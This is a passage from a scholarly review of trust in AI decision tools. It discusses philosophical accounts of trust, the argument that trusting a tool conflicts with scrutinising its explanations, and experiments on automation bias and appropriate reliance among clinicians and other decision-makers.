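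Durán and Pozzi formally define a reliable algorithm as one that consistently gives scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not". A dosing tool that was right six times in ten might pass that test, though no hospital should use it. They acknowledge that a system can count as reliable overall and still tell a patient with cancer that he is healthy. They also worry that when only a few kinds of evidence are available, those few will influence the verdict too much.

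They argue that accuracy is not enough for trust, using the example of a neural network that classifies people as criminals from photographs of their faces. Even if its results were highly accurate, a judge who sentenced someone because of the shape of his nose would violate his rights. This is a strong reason not to let a court rely on the network. It is a weaker reason to think that trusting a machine requires the machine to have good motives, because good intentions in the network would not make the sentence any fairer. The person would still not have had a fair trial, which the court has to provide.

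A person can also trust a trustworthy system for a bad reason. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes eight cases, according to whether someone trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether their reasons are good. The only two desirable cases are trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons. A patient who trusts a well-tested system simply because it is convenient will probably get good advice, but he would trust a dangerous system just as readily if it were equally easy to use. A patient from an ethnic minority has good reason to distrust a diagnostic system if she knows it was trained only on data from other populations.

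The article defines trust as resting on an assessment of the system, so many people who have never assessed anything don't count as trusting it. Nguyen's definition includes them, so we can say that the patient who cares only about convenience trusts the system but shouldn't. The definition alone doesn't explain what is wrong with his trust; we also need to know how he came to stop asking questions and whether the system has earned that trust.

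### Whether to stop using the word

Some critics object less to the idea of trusting AI than to its effects. Joanna Bryson argues that companies will use talk of trustworthy AI to avoid liability by blaming a system's autonomy when something goes wrong. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that encouraging trust in medical AI could weaken the deeper moral trust that patients have in doctors. Both objections are about how people should talk, so they could be right even if Nguyen is right about how people think.

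Viehoff treats this as a problem of conceptual engineering, which asks what concept people should have, and not only which one they have now. He finds neither agent-directed nor broader concepts of trust clearly better if everyone shares the same concept and knows what it means. The danger is that people will apply the word to machines while still associating it with good will and responsibility. They might then credit a product with qualities it lacks, or hold its makers less responsible for it.

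He doubts that this settles the matter for two reasons. First, there is empirical evidence that people who think AI can be judged trustworthy are no more likely than others to regard it as fully morally responsible. Second, philosophers could remove the confusion by explaining the broader concept better, instead of persuading everyone to stop using the word for machines.

Viehoff's main argument develops his warning that agent-directed accounts make it hard to distrust machines. Large companies make systems that are hard to understand, and the companies' aims may differ from those of people who have little choice about using the systems. Viehoff thinks these people should be able to express distrust, partly because this can put pressure on a system's designers, much as a parent's trust is sometimes meant to make a teenager more responsible. He is drawn to moderate accounts such as Nickel's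 because a concept of trust with no expectations about what a system ought to do would put less pressure on anyone.

A critic could answer that people should direct their distrust at the company, since Jones allowed that firms can be trusted. That would often be right, but a clinician who checks a tool's doses because it handles kidney disease badly has no complaint about the company's honesty, and her colleagues need to know which doses to check. Viehoff admits that the choice of concept partly depends on effects that are hard to predict. His argument best supports keeping the word "distrust", and an advertiser could still exploit the warm associations of "trust".

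### Systems that converse and act

Most of this debate is about systems that return a score or a diagnosis. A system that holds conversations and carries out tasks seems closer to what agent-directed accounts require. Suppose a clinician tells such an assistant that she is counting on it to watch a patient's blood results overnight, and it replies that it will alert her if they get worse. A colleague who wrote the same reply would have made a commitment in Hawley's sense. The assistant must also decide which changes are worth waking her for, so it has some of the discretion that Baier thought people give to those they trust.

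Some philosophers attributed a limited form of agency to AI before such cases became pressing. Georg Starke and colleagues give the example of a key that cannot be removed from its lock until the door is locked. They say the key has a minimal kind of agency because it helps make people lock the door, and that an AI system can have agency in a similarly weak sense. Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh think that reserving agency for humans is unjustified, and that we should look at how a system functions and how others perceive it. On their approach, it would count in the assistant's favour if it watched the results more carefully when someone said she was depending on it.

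But a kind of agency that even a key can have is not enough for good will or responsibility. The overnight assistant comes closer than the key, because its behaviour could resemble the responsiveness Jones described in 2012. Ryan would still say it lacks the feelings involved in caring about someone. Hatherley's question about blame also remains unanswered. If the assistant missed a dangerous result, the patient's family would expect the hospital or the developer to explain and apologise, and an apology generated by the assistant would not satisfy them.

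The ability to converse and act independently weakens the claim that AI systems are plainly machinery, but it doesn't yet make them answerable. Pedeferri suggests that the answer to whether we can trust AI may be "not yet", though he adds that even a conscious AI would not necessarily be a moral agent. In 2023, Zanotti and colleagues called AI systems with consciousness, free will and full moral judgement a conjecture, and preferred to discuss existing systems.

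The way a system talks may also lead people to see more agency in it than it has. Zanotti and colleagues mention Replika, a chatbot marketed as a virtual friend, and note that the European guidelines say AI systems should not present themselves to users as human. Viehoff cites experiments in which young adults were more likely than older people to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous. If someone trusts a chatbot because she believes it cares about her, Tallant's objection applies to her, though it didn't apply to the climber with her rope.

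The clinician doesn't have to believe anything of that kind. On Nguyen's account, she trusts the assistant if she goes to bed without wondering about the blood results and would dismiss the question if it occurred to her. The same would be true if the assistant were a simple alarm with a fixed threshold.

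## Whether a decision-maker can both trust an AI tool and examine its explanations

Guidelines often call for decision support tools that are both trusted and explainable. Explainable AI methods are meant to show people why a system produced a given output. A global explanation describes how the whole model works, while a local explanation concerns a single output. A dosing tool might give a local explanation by listing the facts about a patient that most lowered the recommended dose.

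Many researchers assume that explanations lead people to trust a system. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, calls this the explainability-trust hypothesis, a term from Kästner and colleagues. The assumption is still common. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) says that explanations help increase trust by making a system seem transparent, and can encourage people to use it. Kearns says researchers aim for explainability partly because trust is hard to define and measure. He objects that they cannot be confident that explanations produce trust without knowing what trust is.

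An explanation can also give people a reason not to trust a tool. If a tool lowered a dose because of the patient's postcode, a clinician who learned this should probably ignore the recommendation. The survey points out that researchers who want explanations to increase trust in AI tend to neglect this use. Atf and Lewis borrow a related distinction from Dwyer. Trust enforcement means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, while trust empowerment means giving them everything they need to decide for themselves. A company that practises trust empowerment cannot promise that its explanations will increase trust.

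### The argument that trust and scrutiny conflict

Suppose that a clinician has come to trust a tool, whether or not explanations helped. Narayanan and Tan (2023), in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, ask whether its explanations can still do what people wanted them for. They argue that they cannot:

1. Explanations serve their moral purposes only if the decision-maker monitors them carefully and reflects critically on their content.
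2. This requires a deliberative attitude toward the tool.
3. Trusting the tool involves a disposition to put questions about its reliability out of mind, which is Nguyen's unquestioning attitude.
4. Nobody can have both attitudes to the same tool at the same time.
5. So a decision-maker cannot both trust a tool and make proper use of its explanations.

They call the result an "intractable implementation gap". A hospital's AI policy can require clinicians both to trust a tool and to examine its explanations, but a clinician cannot do both when she prescribes.

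The argument depends on explanations having purposes other than getting people to use a tool. Narayanan and Tan compare the usual view to the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory from information systems research in which features such as ease of use matter only as means to acceptance. If acceptance were the only aim, it wouldn't matter whether clinicians stopped reading explanations once they trusted the tool. But explanations can also help clinicians make better decisions, and the people affected by those decisions may need explanations to contest an unfair one, seek a remedy or give informed consent.

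Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, give another moral reason to want systems that people can understand. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they make decisions about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, a doctor who did not consider why a tool recommended a dose might wrong her patient even if the dose was correct.

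Narayanan and Tan give the example of Zoe, a clinician who uses an AI tool for prescribing. They think someone like Zoe could well help develop the tool, by having her clinical experience and expertise translated into the model's parameters. If she believes the finished tool suits her needs and concerns, she is more likely to keep an unquestioning attitude when she uses it.

Suppose Zoe's tool recommends a dose for an elderly man and lists his weight, 176 kilograms, as the main reason. He weighs about 80 kilograms, but someone typed his weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms. Anyone who compared the explanation with the man in the room would notice the mistake. Because Zoe trusts the tool, though, she only glances at the explanation before signing the prescription, and she misses the error.

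Zoe's experience of developing the tool should make her better than most clinicians at spotting its errors, but it may also make her less inclined to look for them. Health Education England's *Factors affecting confidence in AI during CRDM* (CRDM is clinical reasoning and decision making) similarly warns that a little familiarity with AI from previous use can be dangerous if it leads staff to "an unquestioning preference for AI-derived information".

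Someone who agrees with Ryan that nobody can really trust an AI system can still accept this argument. Narayanan and Tan point out that people can take the same attitude to a tool as to a person they trust, and that this is sometimes desirable. They also allow that Nguyen's account may describe only part of what trusting a tool involves, but their third step requires only that trust includes the unquestioning attitude.

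### When an explanation fosters trust

A year earlier, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) tried to define when explanations foster trust. They built on the account of trust as reliance without monitoring that they had developed with Viganò. In their view, an explanation fosters trust if and only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, the system's actual trustworthiness helps cause that belief, and the belief leads the user to monitor the system less. They would count a physician's trust as unjustified if, for example, he stopped validating a tool's outputs because it now let him see summary statistics about its training data.

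Ferrario and Loi describe four physicians who differ in what they believe about an AI tool and how closely they monitor it. The first has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers, so he has good reason to monitor it very little. A more careful physician also has a justified belief that the tool is useful, but keeps supervising it to catch obvious errors. An enthusiast monitors it very little because colleagues have praised it or it is easy to use. A sceptic who started the job a few days ago has no view of the tool and checks it closely. Only the first physician has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi think explanations are supposed to foster.

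They doubt that explanations do much to produce this kind of trust. A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy without any explanations. It would be a mistake to trust an explainable tool tested on limited data more than an unexplained one that had succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. A physician who uses an explanation to decide whether an output is wrong is also monitoring the tool, so on their account he trusts it less.

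Ferrario and Loi asked when explanations foster trust, and concluded that a user who keeps examining explanations does not fully trust the tool. Narayanan and Tan present their paper as a natural extension of this work, asking whether explanations still serve their moral purposes once trust exists. Ferrario and Loi had already found the conflict between trust and examination, so Narayanan and Tan mainly add the moral consequence that a user who trusts the tool gives up benefits that explanations were meant to provide.

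Explanations can still be useful to a doctor who does not fully trust a tool. In Ferrario and Loi's main example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether an image shows skin cancer. He is tempted to ignore the system, but knows that it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He looks at an explanation that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. The highlighted parts are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement.

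The explanation has helped the doctor and the system reach a better decision together, without making the system more accurate. Ferrario and Loi call such a pair an "AI-user dyad". They argue that explanations can give patients a reason to trust the pair, partly because the doctor does not fully trust the system.

### Whether the two attitudes exclude each other

A clinician could question a tool first and trust it later, rather than do both at once. Zoe might study the tool's explanations during a trial and stop questioning it only once she is satisfied that it works. Narayanan and Tan can accept this, because they ask about explanations after trust has formed. Ferrario and Loi consider a similar objection, that monitoring a tool for a while can increase trust if things go well. They reply that monitoring can increase only future trust, and only if the explanations helped developers improve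 the tool. Even then, other kinds of tests must show the improvement, so the explanations contribute only indirectly.

Their reply is convincing for a tool tested on thousands of patients like Zoe's. If her patients are unusual, seeing that the tool takes the right things into account may give her some useful evidence. But neither the trial nor the tests would protect the elderly man. The mistake about his weight was only in his record, so Zoe could find it only by looking at the tool's explanation for his case when she prescribed for him.

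Since a strong enough reason can overturn the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes, Zoe could also trust the tool and consult an explanation only when a dose seemed wrong. Similarly, the dermatologist looks at the explanation only after the system has contradicted him. Trust in doctors can work this way too. BMJ's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) notes that we don't expect clinicians to have full access to their own reasoning. We trust them partly because they are willing to explain their thinking when asked, which lets us contest it.

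This is the best reply to the argument, because it shows that having an explanation available does not conflict with trust. But under this arrangement, explanations help only with outputs that the user already doubts. If the drug's dose varies widely between patients, a dose more than twice the correct one might look normal to Zoe, and she would have no reason to open the explanation.

Zoe could also trust the tool only partly. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that trust in scientists and AI developers as sources of knowledge comes in degrees, depending on how uncertain we are about the basis of their results. The unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes also comes in degrees, and it can be limited to a domain. Zoe might trust the tool's doses for most adults but examine every explanation for patients with kidney disease. This is sensible if she knows the tool's weaknesses,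 but it would not help with mistakes outside the areas she chose to check.

If Zoe instead trusted the tool a little less for every patient, she would examine more explanations and spend more time on each prescription. This suggests that the fourth step is too strong. A clinician who trusts a tool more will examine fewer of its explanations, but she can trust it to some degree and still examine some of them.

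Nguyen's example of Esi, who studies how memory fails but still acts on particular memories, suggests another reply. Zoe could likewise question how the tool works in general while accepting each dose it recommends. This reply works for global explanations but not for local ones, because to reflect critically on the explanation of a particular dose, Zoe has to ask whether that dose is right.

Zoe could also read a local explanation without questioning the tool at all, perhaps only to tell the patient why she chose his dose. This serves one of the moral purposes of explanations, since it helps him give informed consent. It might also reveal the mistake, because he could correct the weight if she told him the tool had based the dose on 176 kilograms.

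Explanations can also be useful after the decision. Narayanan and Tan acknowledge that investigators can use them to find out how a harmful malfunction happened and how to prevent another, even if the decision-maker had stopped scrutinising them. Peters mentions LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Developers and users can apply these methods to check whether characteristics such as race or gender unduly affected a system's classifications. Investigators and developers can use explanations in these ways even if Zoe does not question her tool.

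The first step of the argument therefore holds only for purposes that depend on the decision-maker's own scrutiny, such as catching a wrong or unfair output before she acts on it. For these purposes, trust and scrutiny are still in tension, especially when the output looks ordinary. A clinician who trusts the tool is unlikely to examine its explanation closely, and a later investigation would come too late to help the patient.

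### Changing what trust or explainability means

Narayanan and Tan suggest that the solution may be to rethink what trust and explainability involve. They note that many experimental researchers already equate trust with appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. On this definition, trusting a system does not conflict with examining its explanations, because examining them is one way to find out when to override it. Narayanan and Tan say that anyone who wants to keep trust and reliance strictly separate must argue against this usage, and they cite Ryan's work as one attempt to do so.

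Another definition, from a widely used theory of trust in organisations by Mayer and colleagues, separates trust from monitoring. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, notes this separation and adds that the theory can still explain why monitoring sometimes damages trust. Constant monitoring may make an employee think her employer less benevolent, and so trust the employer less. A dosing tool cannot lose trust in Zoe this way, so this kind of damage is no reason for her to avoid examining its explanations. The conflict in her case comes from her own attention and habits.

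Zoe would still have to decide how many explanations to examine in a busy clinic, even if new definitions made the hospital's AI policy consistent. A hospital that asks for appropriate reliance describes the result it wants but not how she can achieve it. She could achieve it by luck, by accepting every dose in a week when the tool made no mistakes. The review similarly distinguishes trust that matches what a system can do from trust that a person has good grounds for.

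A hospital should at least explain what it means by "trust". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds it unclear what trusting AI means beyond relying on it. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, distinguishes eight senses of trust, depending on whether it is moral or epistemic, individual or collective, and in outputs alone or the whole process behind them. He thinks moral, individual trust in outputs "actively resists transparency" because it rests on an unquestioning attitude. In his view, only epistemic, collective trust in the whole process is appropriate for AI.

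This classification does not fit Zoe very well, since she can stop questioning a tool's doses without having any moral expectations of it. Isaac's warning about misunderstandings does apply to her, because a developer might call a tool trustworthy on the grounds that the company tested it well and keeps monitoring it, while Zoe takes the word to mean that she does not need to check individual doses.

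People could also change what they mean by explainability. If a tool only had to be able to give an explanation on request to count as explainable, Zoe could trust it and still ask for one when a dose worried her. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) reports an argument that transparency may do more to manage a lack of trust than to create trust, because it gives people more control and so reduces their need to trust. The paper also points out that people who rely on an explanation must still trust the developer to have represented the system accurately.

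Zoe could therefore have both attitudes at once, questioning the dose while taking for granted the method that explains it. The method could still mislead her. Atf and Lewis warn that an explanatory model may not reflect what the original system computed, even when the two give the same predictions. Peters thinks developers can reduce this risk, for example by hiding the features an explanation highlights and checking whether the system performs worse. Zoe cannot run such tests while prescribing, so she depends on other people's work even when she scrutinises a dose.

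*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that some dependence of this kind may be permanent. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that explanations would have limits even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and no conflict of interest. It also suggests that someone who knows more may find it harder to explain an insight. If so, better explanations could reduce how much Zoe has to take on trust but could not eliminate it.

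### Giving trust and scrutiny to different people

Narayanan and Tan also suggest having one party trust the tool while another deliberates. For example, Zoe might trust the tool while a pharmacist examines the explanation for each prescription before handing over the drug. An audit team could also study a month's explanations together. The pharmacist could notice the wrong weight before the patient took anything. The auditors would be more likely to notice a pattern, such as the tool giving too little importance to kidney disease, but they would notice it too late to help patients who had already taken the wrong dose.

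Ferrario and Loi instead have the doctor examine the tool's explanations, while the patient trusts the doctor and the tool as a pair. This drops the requirement that the doctor fully trust the tool, but it leaves the scrutiny to someone who knows the patient.

It also depends on the doctor using the explanations well, and patients usually cannot tell whether she does. Ferrario and Loi admit that testing a doctor and a tool together is harder than testing the tool alone, and that hospitals are unlikely to show patients data about unreliable doctors. They suggest using explainability as a rough sign that the pair is reliable. But explanations can mislead doctors, and Digital Health Insights (2026) reports research on skin lesions in which adding them may have done more harm than good in some situations. So a tool's explainability is weak evidence that the doctor and the tool work well together.

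Anyone dividing these roles also has to decide who is responsible for mistakes. It would be unfair to tell Zoe to leave the scrutiny to a pharmacist while holding her personally liable for every wrong dose. Narayanan and Tan suggest that a medical regulator could review and validate tools like hers and limit clinicians' liability, so she might not be liable for the tool's errors. This would make trusting the tool less risky for Zoe, but her patients would still need someone to catch the errors.

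Behrends and colleagues describe duties that belong to decision-makers, which raises a further difficulty. If Zoe makes the final decision about the dose, she may still owe the patient some thought of her own, however carefully the pharmacist checks the dose. The hospital could instead count as the decision-maker and meet the duty through its staff, but it would then have to make sure that one of them had really considered the patient's case.

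The person who scrutinizes the tool can also come to trust it. After seeing hundreds of sensible explanations, the pharmacist may start approving prescriptions as readily as Zoe signs them. Each may also assume that the other is checking. Two people would then have approved the prescription without either having thought about the patient's weight, much like Keren's two doctors who base their diagnoses on each other's word. To avoid this, the hospital would have to tell Zoe and the pharmacist exactly which questions each should ask.

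## How far people question AI advice in experiments and at work

Researchers can test whether clinicians like Zoe stop checking AI advice, but the answer depends partly on what they measure. They can ask people how much they trust a system, record how often people follow its advice, or observe whether people check that advice. A clinician might say she distrusts a tool but follow every dose it recommends without checking any. Only observing whether people check comes close to measuring Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, and most experiments don't do this directly.

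### What ratings and agreement leave out

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had 15 people judge simulated loan applications with help from two AI models, one much less accurate than the other. The average trust rating was 2.98 out of 5 among people who saw no explanations and 4.22 among people who could query the system about its recommendations. With about four people in each group, these averages are weak evidence that explanations raise trust ratings, and they don't measure whether anyone examined the applications less carefully.

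A high trust rating may also reflect a different attitude from the one Nguyen describes. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in their review of the psychology of trust, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, explain that moral trust in an AI system depends on whether people think it is ethical and sincere, and on whether it performs well. They also cite a preprint in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Few people question whether the moon will rise, so these participants don't seem to use "trust" for everything they leave unquestioned. When they rate an AI system, they may be judging it much as they would a person.

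Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what people do. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted a system but didn't use it, which may happen when they are anxious about a new technology or think it risky. In a cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts in response to either.

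Agreement with advice has a different weakness as a measure of trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* criticises researchers, including some at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, for measuring programmers' trust by how often they accepted AI-generated code. Programmers may accept code because they are short of time or because little depends on it, and many use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Even a clinician who recalculates every dose will agree with the tool every time if all its doses are correct.

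Appropriate reliance improves on simple agreement by taking into account whether the advice was right. Researchers ask participants for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and let them change their minds. They then calculate two rates:

- Among cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, how often did the person adopt the AI's answer?
- Among cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep their own answer?

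Ideally both rates would be 100%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. Both rates measure how decisions turned out, so they can't establish whether anyone questioned the advice.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it adequately, or to miss problems because an automated system didn't report them. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. In 1990s experiments, people using simulated flight equipment overlooked problems that an automated aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its instructions when their other instruments showed it was wrong.

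*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that complacency about automation and bias toward its advice both come from how people divide their limited attention. Nguyen gives a similar reason why people need unquestioning attitudes. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of automated support, mostly in medicine, and documented how often automation bias occurred and what reduced it.

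In apparent contrast, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a person does. This became known as algorithm aversion. Everett and colleagues add that trust falls especially quickly when an algorithm fails at something people consider easy.

The two findings are compatible, because people can follow errors they don't notice and still reject an algorithm once they see it err. But algorithm aversion suggests that many people don't have a settled attitude of trust in algorithms. If one bad forecast makes someone question every later forecast, they were probably closer to Nguyen's neutral state than to trust.

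### How little time people spend on explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more direct observations of whether people check AI advice, although it was designed to test how the presentation of explanations affects trust. The researchers had assumed that participants would read the explanations. They recruited people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. Their analysis covers 283 participants, who each made 15 predictions from a table of grades, family background and other facts. For each prediction, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had mattered most, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

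In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. As an attention check, the researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% failed the check. Some might have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong, but the short reading times suggest that most missed it.

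These people may not have trusted the AI unquestioningly, because everyone who took the hidden test had already chosen the answer that the AI went on to suggest. Across the whole study, participants took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Someone who skips an explanation after the AI has confirmed her answer may be trusting her own judgement rather than the AI's. She has already settled the question, and the explanation gives her no reason to reconsider it.

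When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones only slightly. Longer explanations didn't necessarily help. Participants with no AI experience who read text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong.

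The participants were paid volunteers with no stake in the outcome, and most had no expertise in student support. Nobody told them during the task whether their answers were correct. Spillner and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory because they had designed the study to answer other questions. Clinicians might read more carefully, but if they too mainly read explanations when a tool contradicts them, they will rarely catch an error that they share with it.

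### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have often tested whether doctors check advice by giving them wrong advice and seeing how their answers change. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

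No AI system produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from one. The errors were also much more frequent than a hospital should tolerate. But the drop was large even among experts, which suggests that professional experience is probably not enough to protect people from bad advice.

More recent trials use advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted serious errors into three of the six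 for the other half.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Average scores were 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

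The trial shows that bad advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among physicians who had learned to be critical of it. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from uncritical acceptance. Physicians in the first group had help with all six cases. A physician in the second group who checked everything and rejected all three errors would still have had to solve those three cases alone, so she might well have scored lower. To separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice, researchers need a group that receives no advice.

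*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. They were significantly less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when they worked alone.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves but told some physicians that it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether or not they were told it came from an AI. So at least some apparent trust in AI may be a more general readiness to accept advice.

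### When checking leads people to the wrong answer

People can also follow bad advice after examining it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited source supported it. They could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes but also replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

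The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. Chanda and colleagues point out that automation bias would have produced a different pattern, since people who deferred indiscriminately would hardly ever have kept a correct answer that CORA contradicted.

The physicians' answers depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's sources supported it. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of its sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When CORA was right, though, seeing support helped them, because they were more than twice as likely to adopt its answer if they thought a source supported it.

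These physicians did question CORA's answer, since the task required them to assess every source. In many cases they asked whether the answer was supported, wrongly concluded that it was, and gave up a correct answer. Nguyen would not count this as unquestioning trust, but researchers who record only how often people follow wrong advice could not tell the two apart.

The figures for wrong but apparently supported answers come from only 23 cases. The researchers didn't assign support at random, so an answer that sounded plausible might have persuaded physicians both that its source supported it and that it was correct. The physicians were answering examination-style questions, so there was no patient to correct wrong information or be harmed by a wrong answer.

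### Making people answer first

Chanda's physicians and Spillner's participants all had to answer before they saw the AI's answer. This is a cognitive forcing design, which interrupts automatic acceptance, and researchers have tested such designs as remedies for automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier work that cognitive forcing reduces the bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. Explanations helped in one series of five studies with 731 people, but only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out an answer independently.

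*AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in a study where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. The failure was clearest among participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking. People may also dislike being made to answer first, as participants did in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that Spillner's team cite.

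People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can become too attached to their answers. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer participants spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. They suggest that this design may lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 228 physicians that avoided this problem. The researchers hid the AI's advice for one randomly chosen case per physician, so they could measure unaided decisions without asking anyone to answer twice.

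Another approach is to warn people when advice may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that had been added deliberately. Half the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw a score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

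The warnings seem to have improved decisions, but not necessarily by making physicians more inclined to question AI. Physicians would have benefited from looking harder at every recommendation marked red, but also from simply doing what the traffic light indicated. In the second case, they would have shifted their unquestioning attitude from the recommendations to the traffic light.

### When people ignore good advice

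Some results suggest that people often question AI too much, or at least use it too little, although experiments with deliberately wrong advice naturally make deference look dangerous. Spillner's participants rejected the AI's correct suggestion in about half the cases where they had started with the wrong answer, and Chanda's physicians did so in more than a third.

A well-known trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, supports the same conclusion. It tested whether a language model helps physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, some with the model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant.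 The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

The physicians with the model could apparently have done much better by relying on it more, but we can't tell from a low score why they didn't. Some may have rejected good answers, while others may have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answers. The test also used written cases, in which someone had already collected and selected the relevant facts.

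Later trials found larger benefits. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 to decide how to manage patients' care scored higher than those who didn't, but they took longer and still did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnoses whether physicians saw it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians working with the AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

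The published counts in Chanda's study imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians using their own judgement were right in 82.6%. If they had always adopted CORA's answer, they would have lost the 31 correct answers they kept when it was wrong, but gained 61 by accepting corrections they had rejected. On these questions, a physician who never questioned CORA would therefore have made fewer mistakes than the average physician who checked the sources.

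This shows that a low rate of overriding a tool is not by itself a sign of bad decisions. Unquestioning physicians would not necessarily be safer in a clinic, though, because the total treats every mistake as equally serious and CORA might do worse on real patients than on multiple-choice questions.

Professionals may have reasons for caution that accuracy scores don't capture. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, cite interviews with 21 nurses and supervisors, 38% of whom worried about the reliability of AI or the loss of human oversight. Having too few nurses on a night shift can harm patients, so a planner can reasonably want more than good average performance. In Rollwagen's own study of a scheduling tool, nurses and shift planners often misread information about how uncertain its forecasts were, and became less confident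 in their decisions. They liked explanations of the tool's advice, but the explanations didn't significantly change how often they accepted it.

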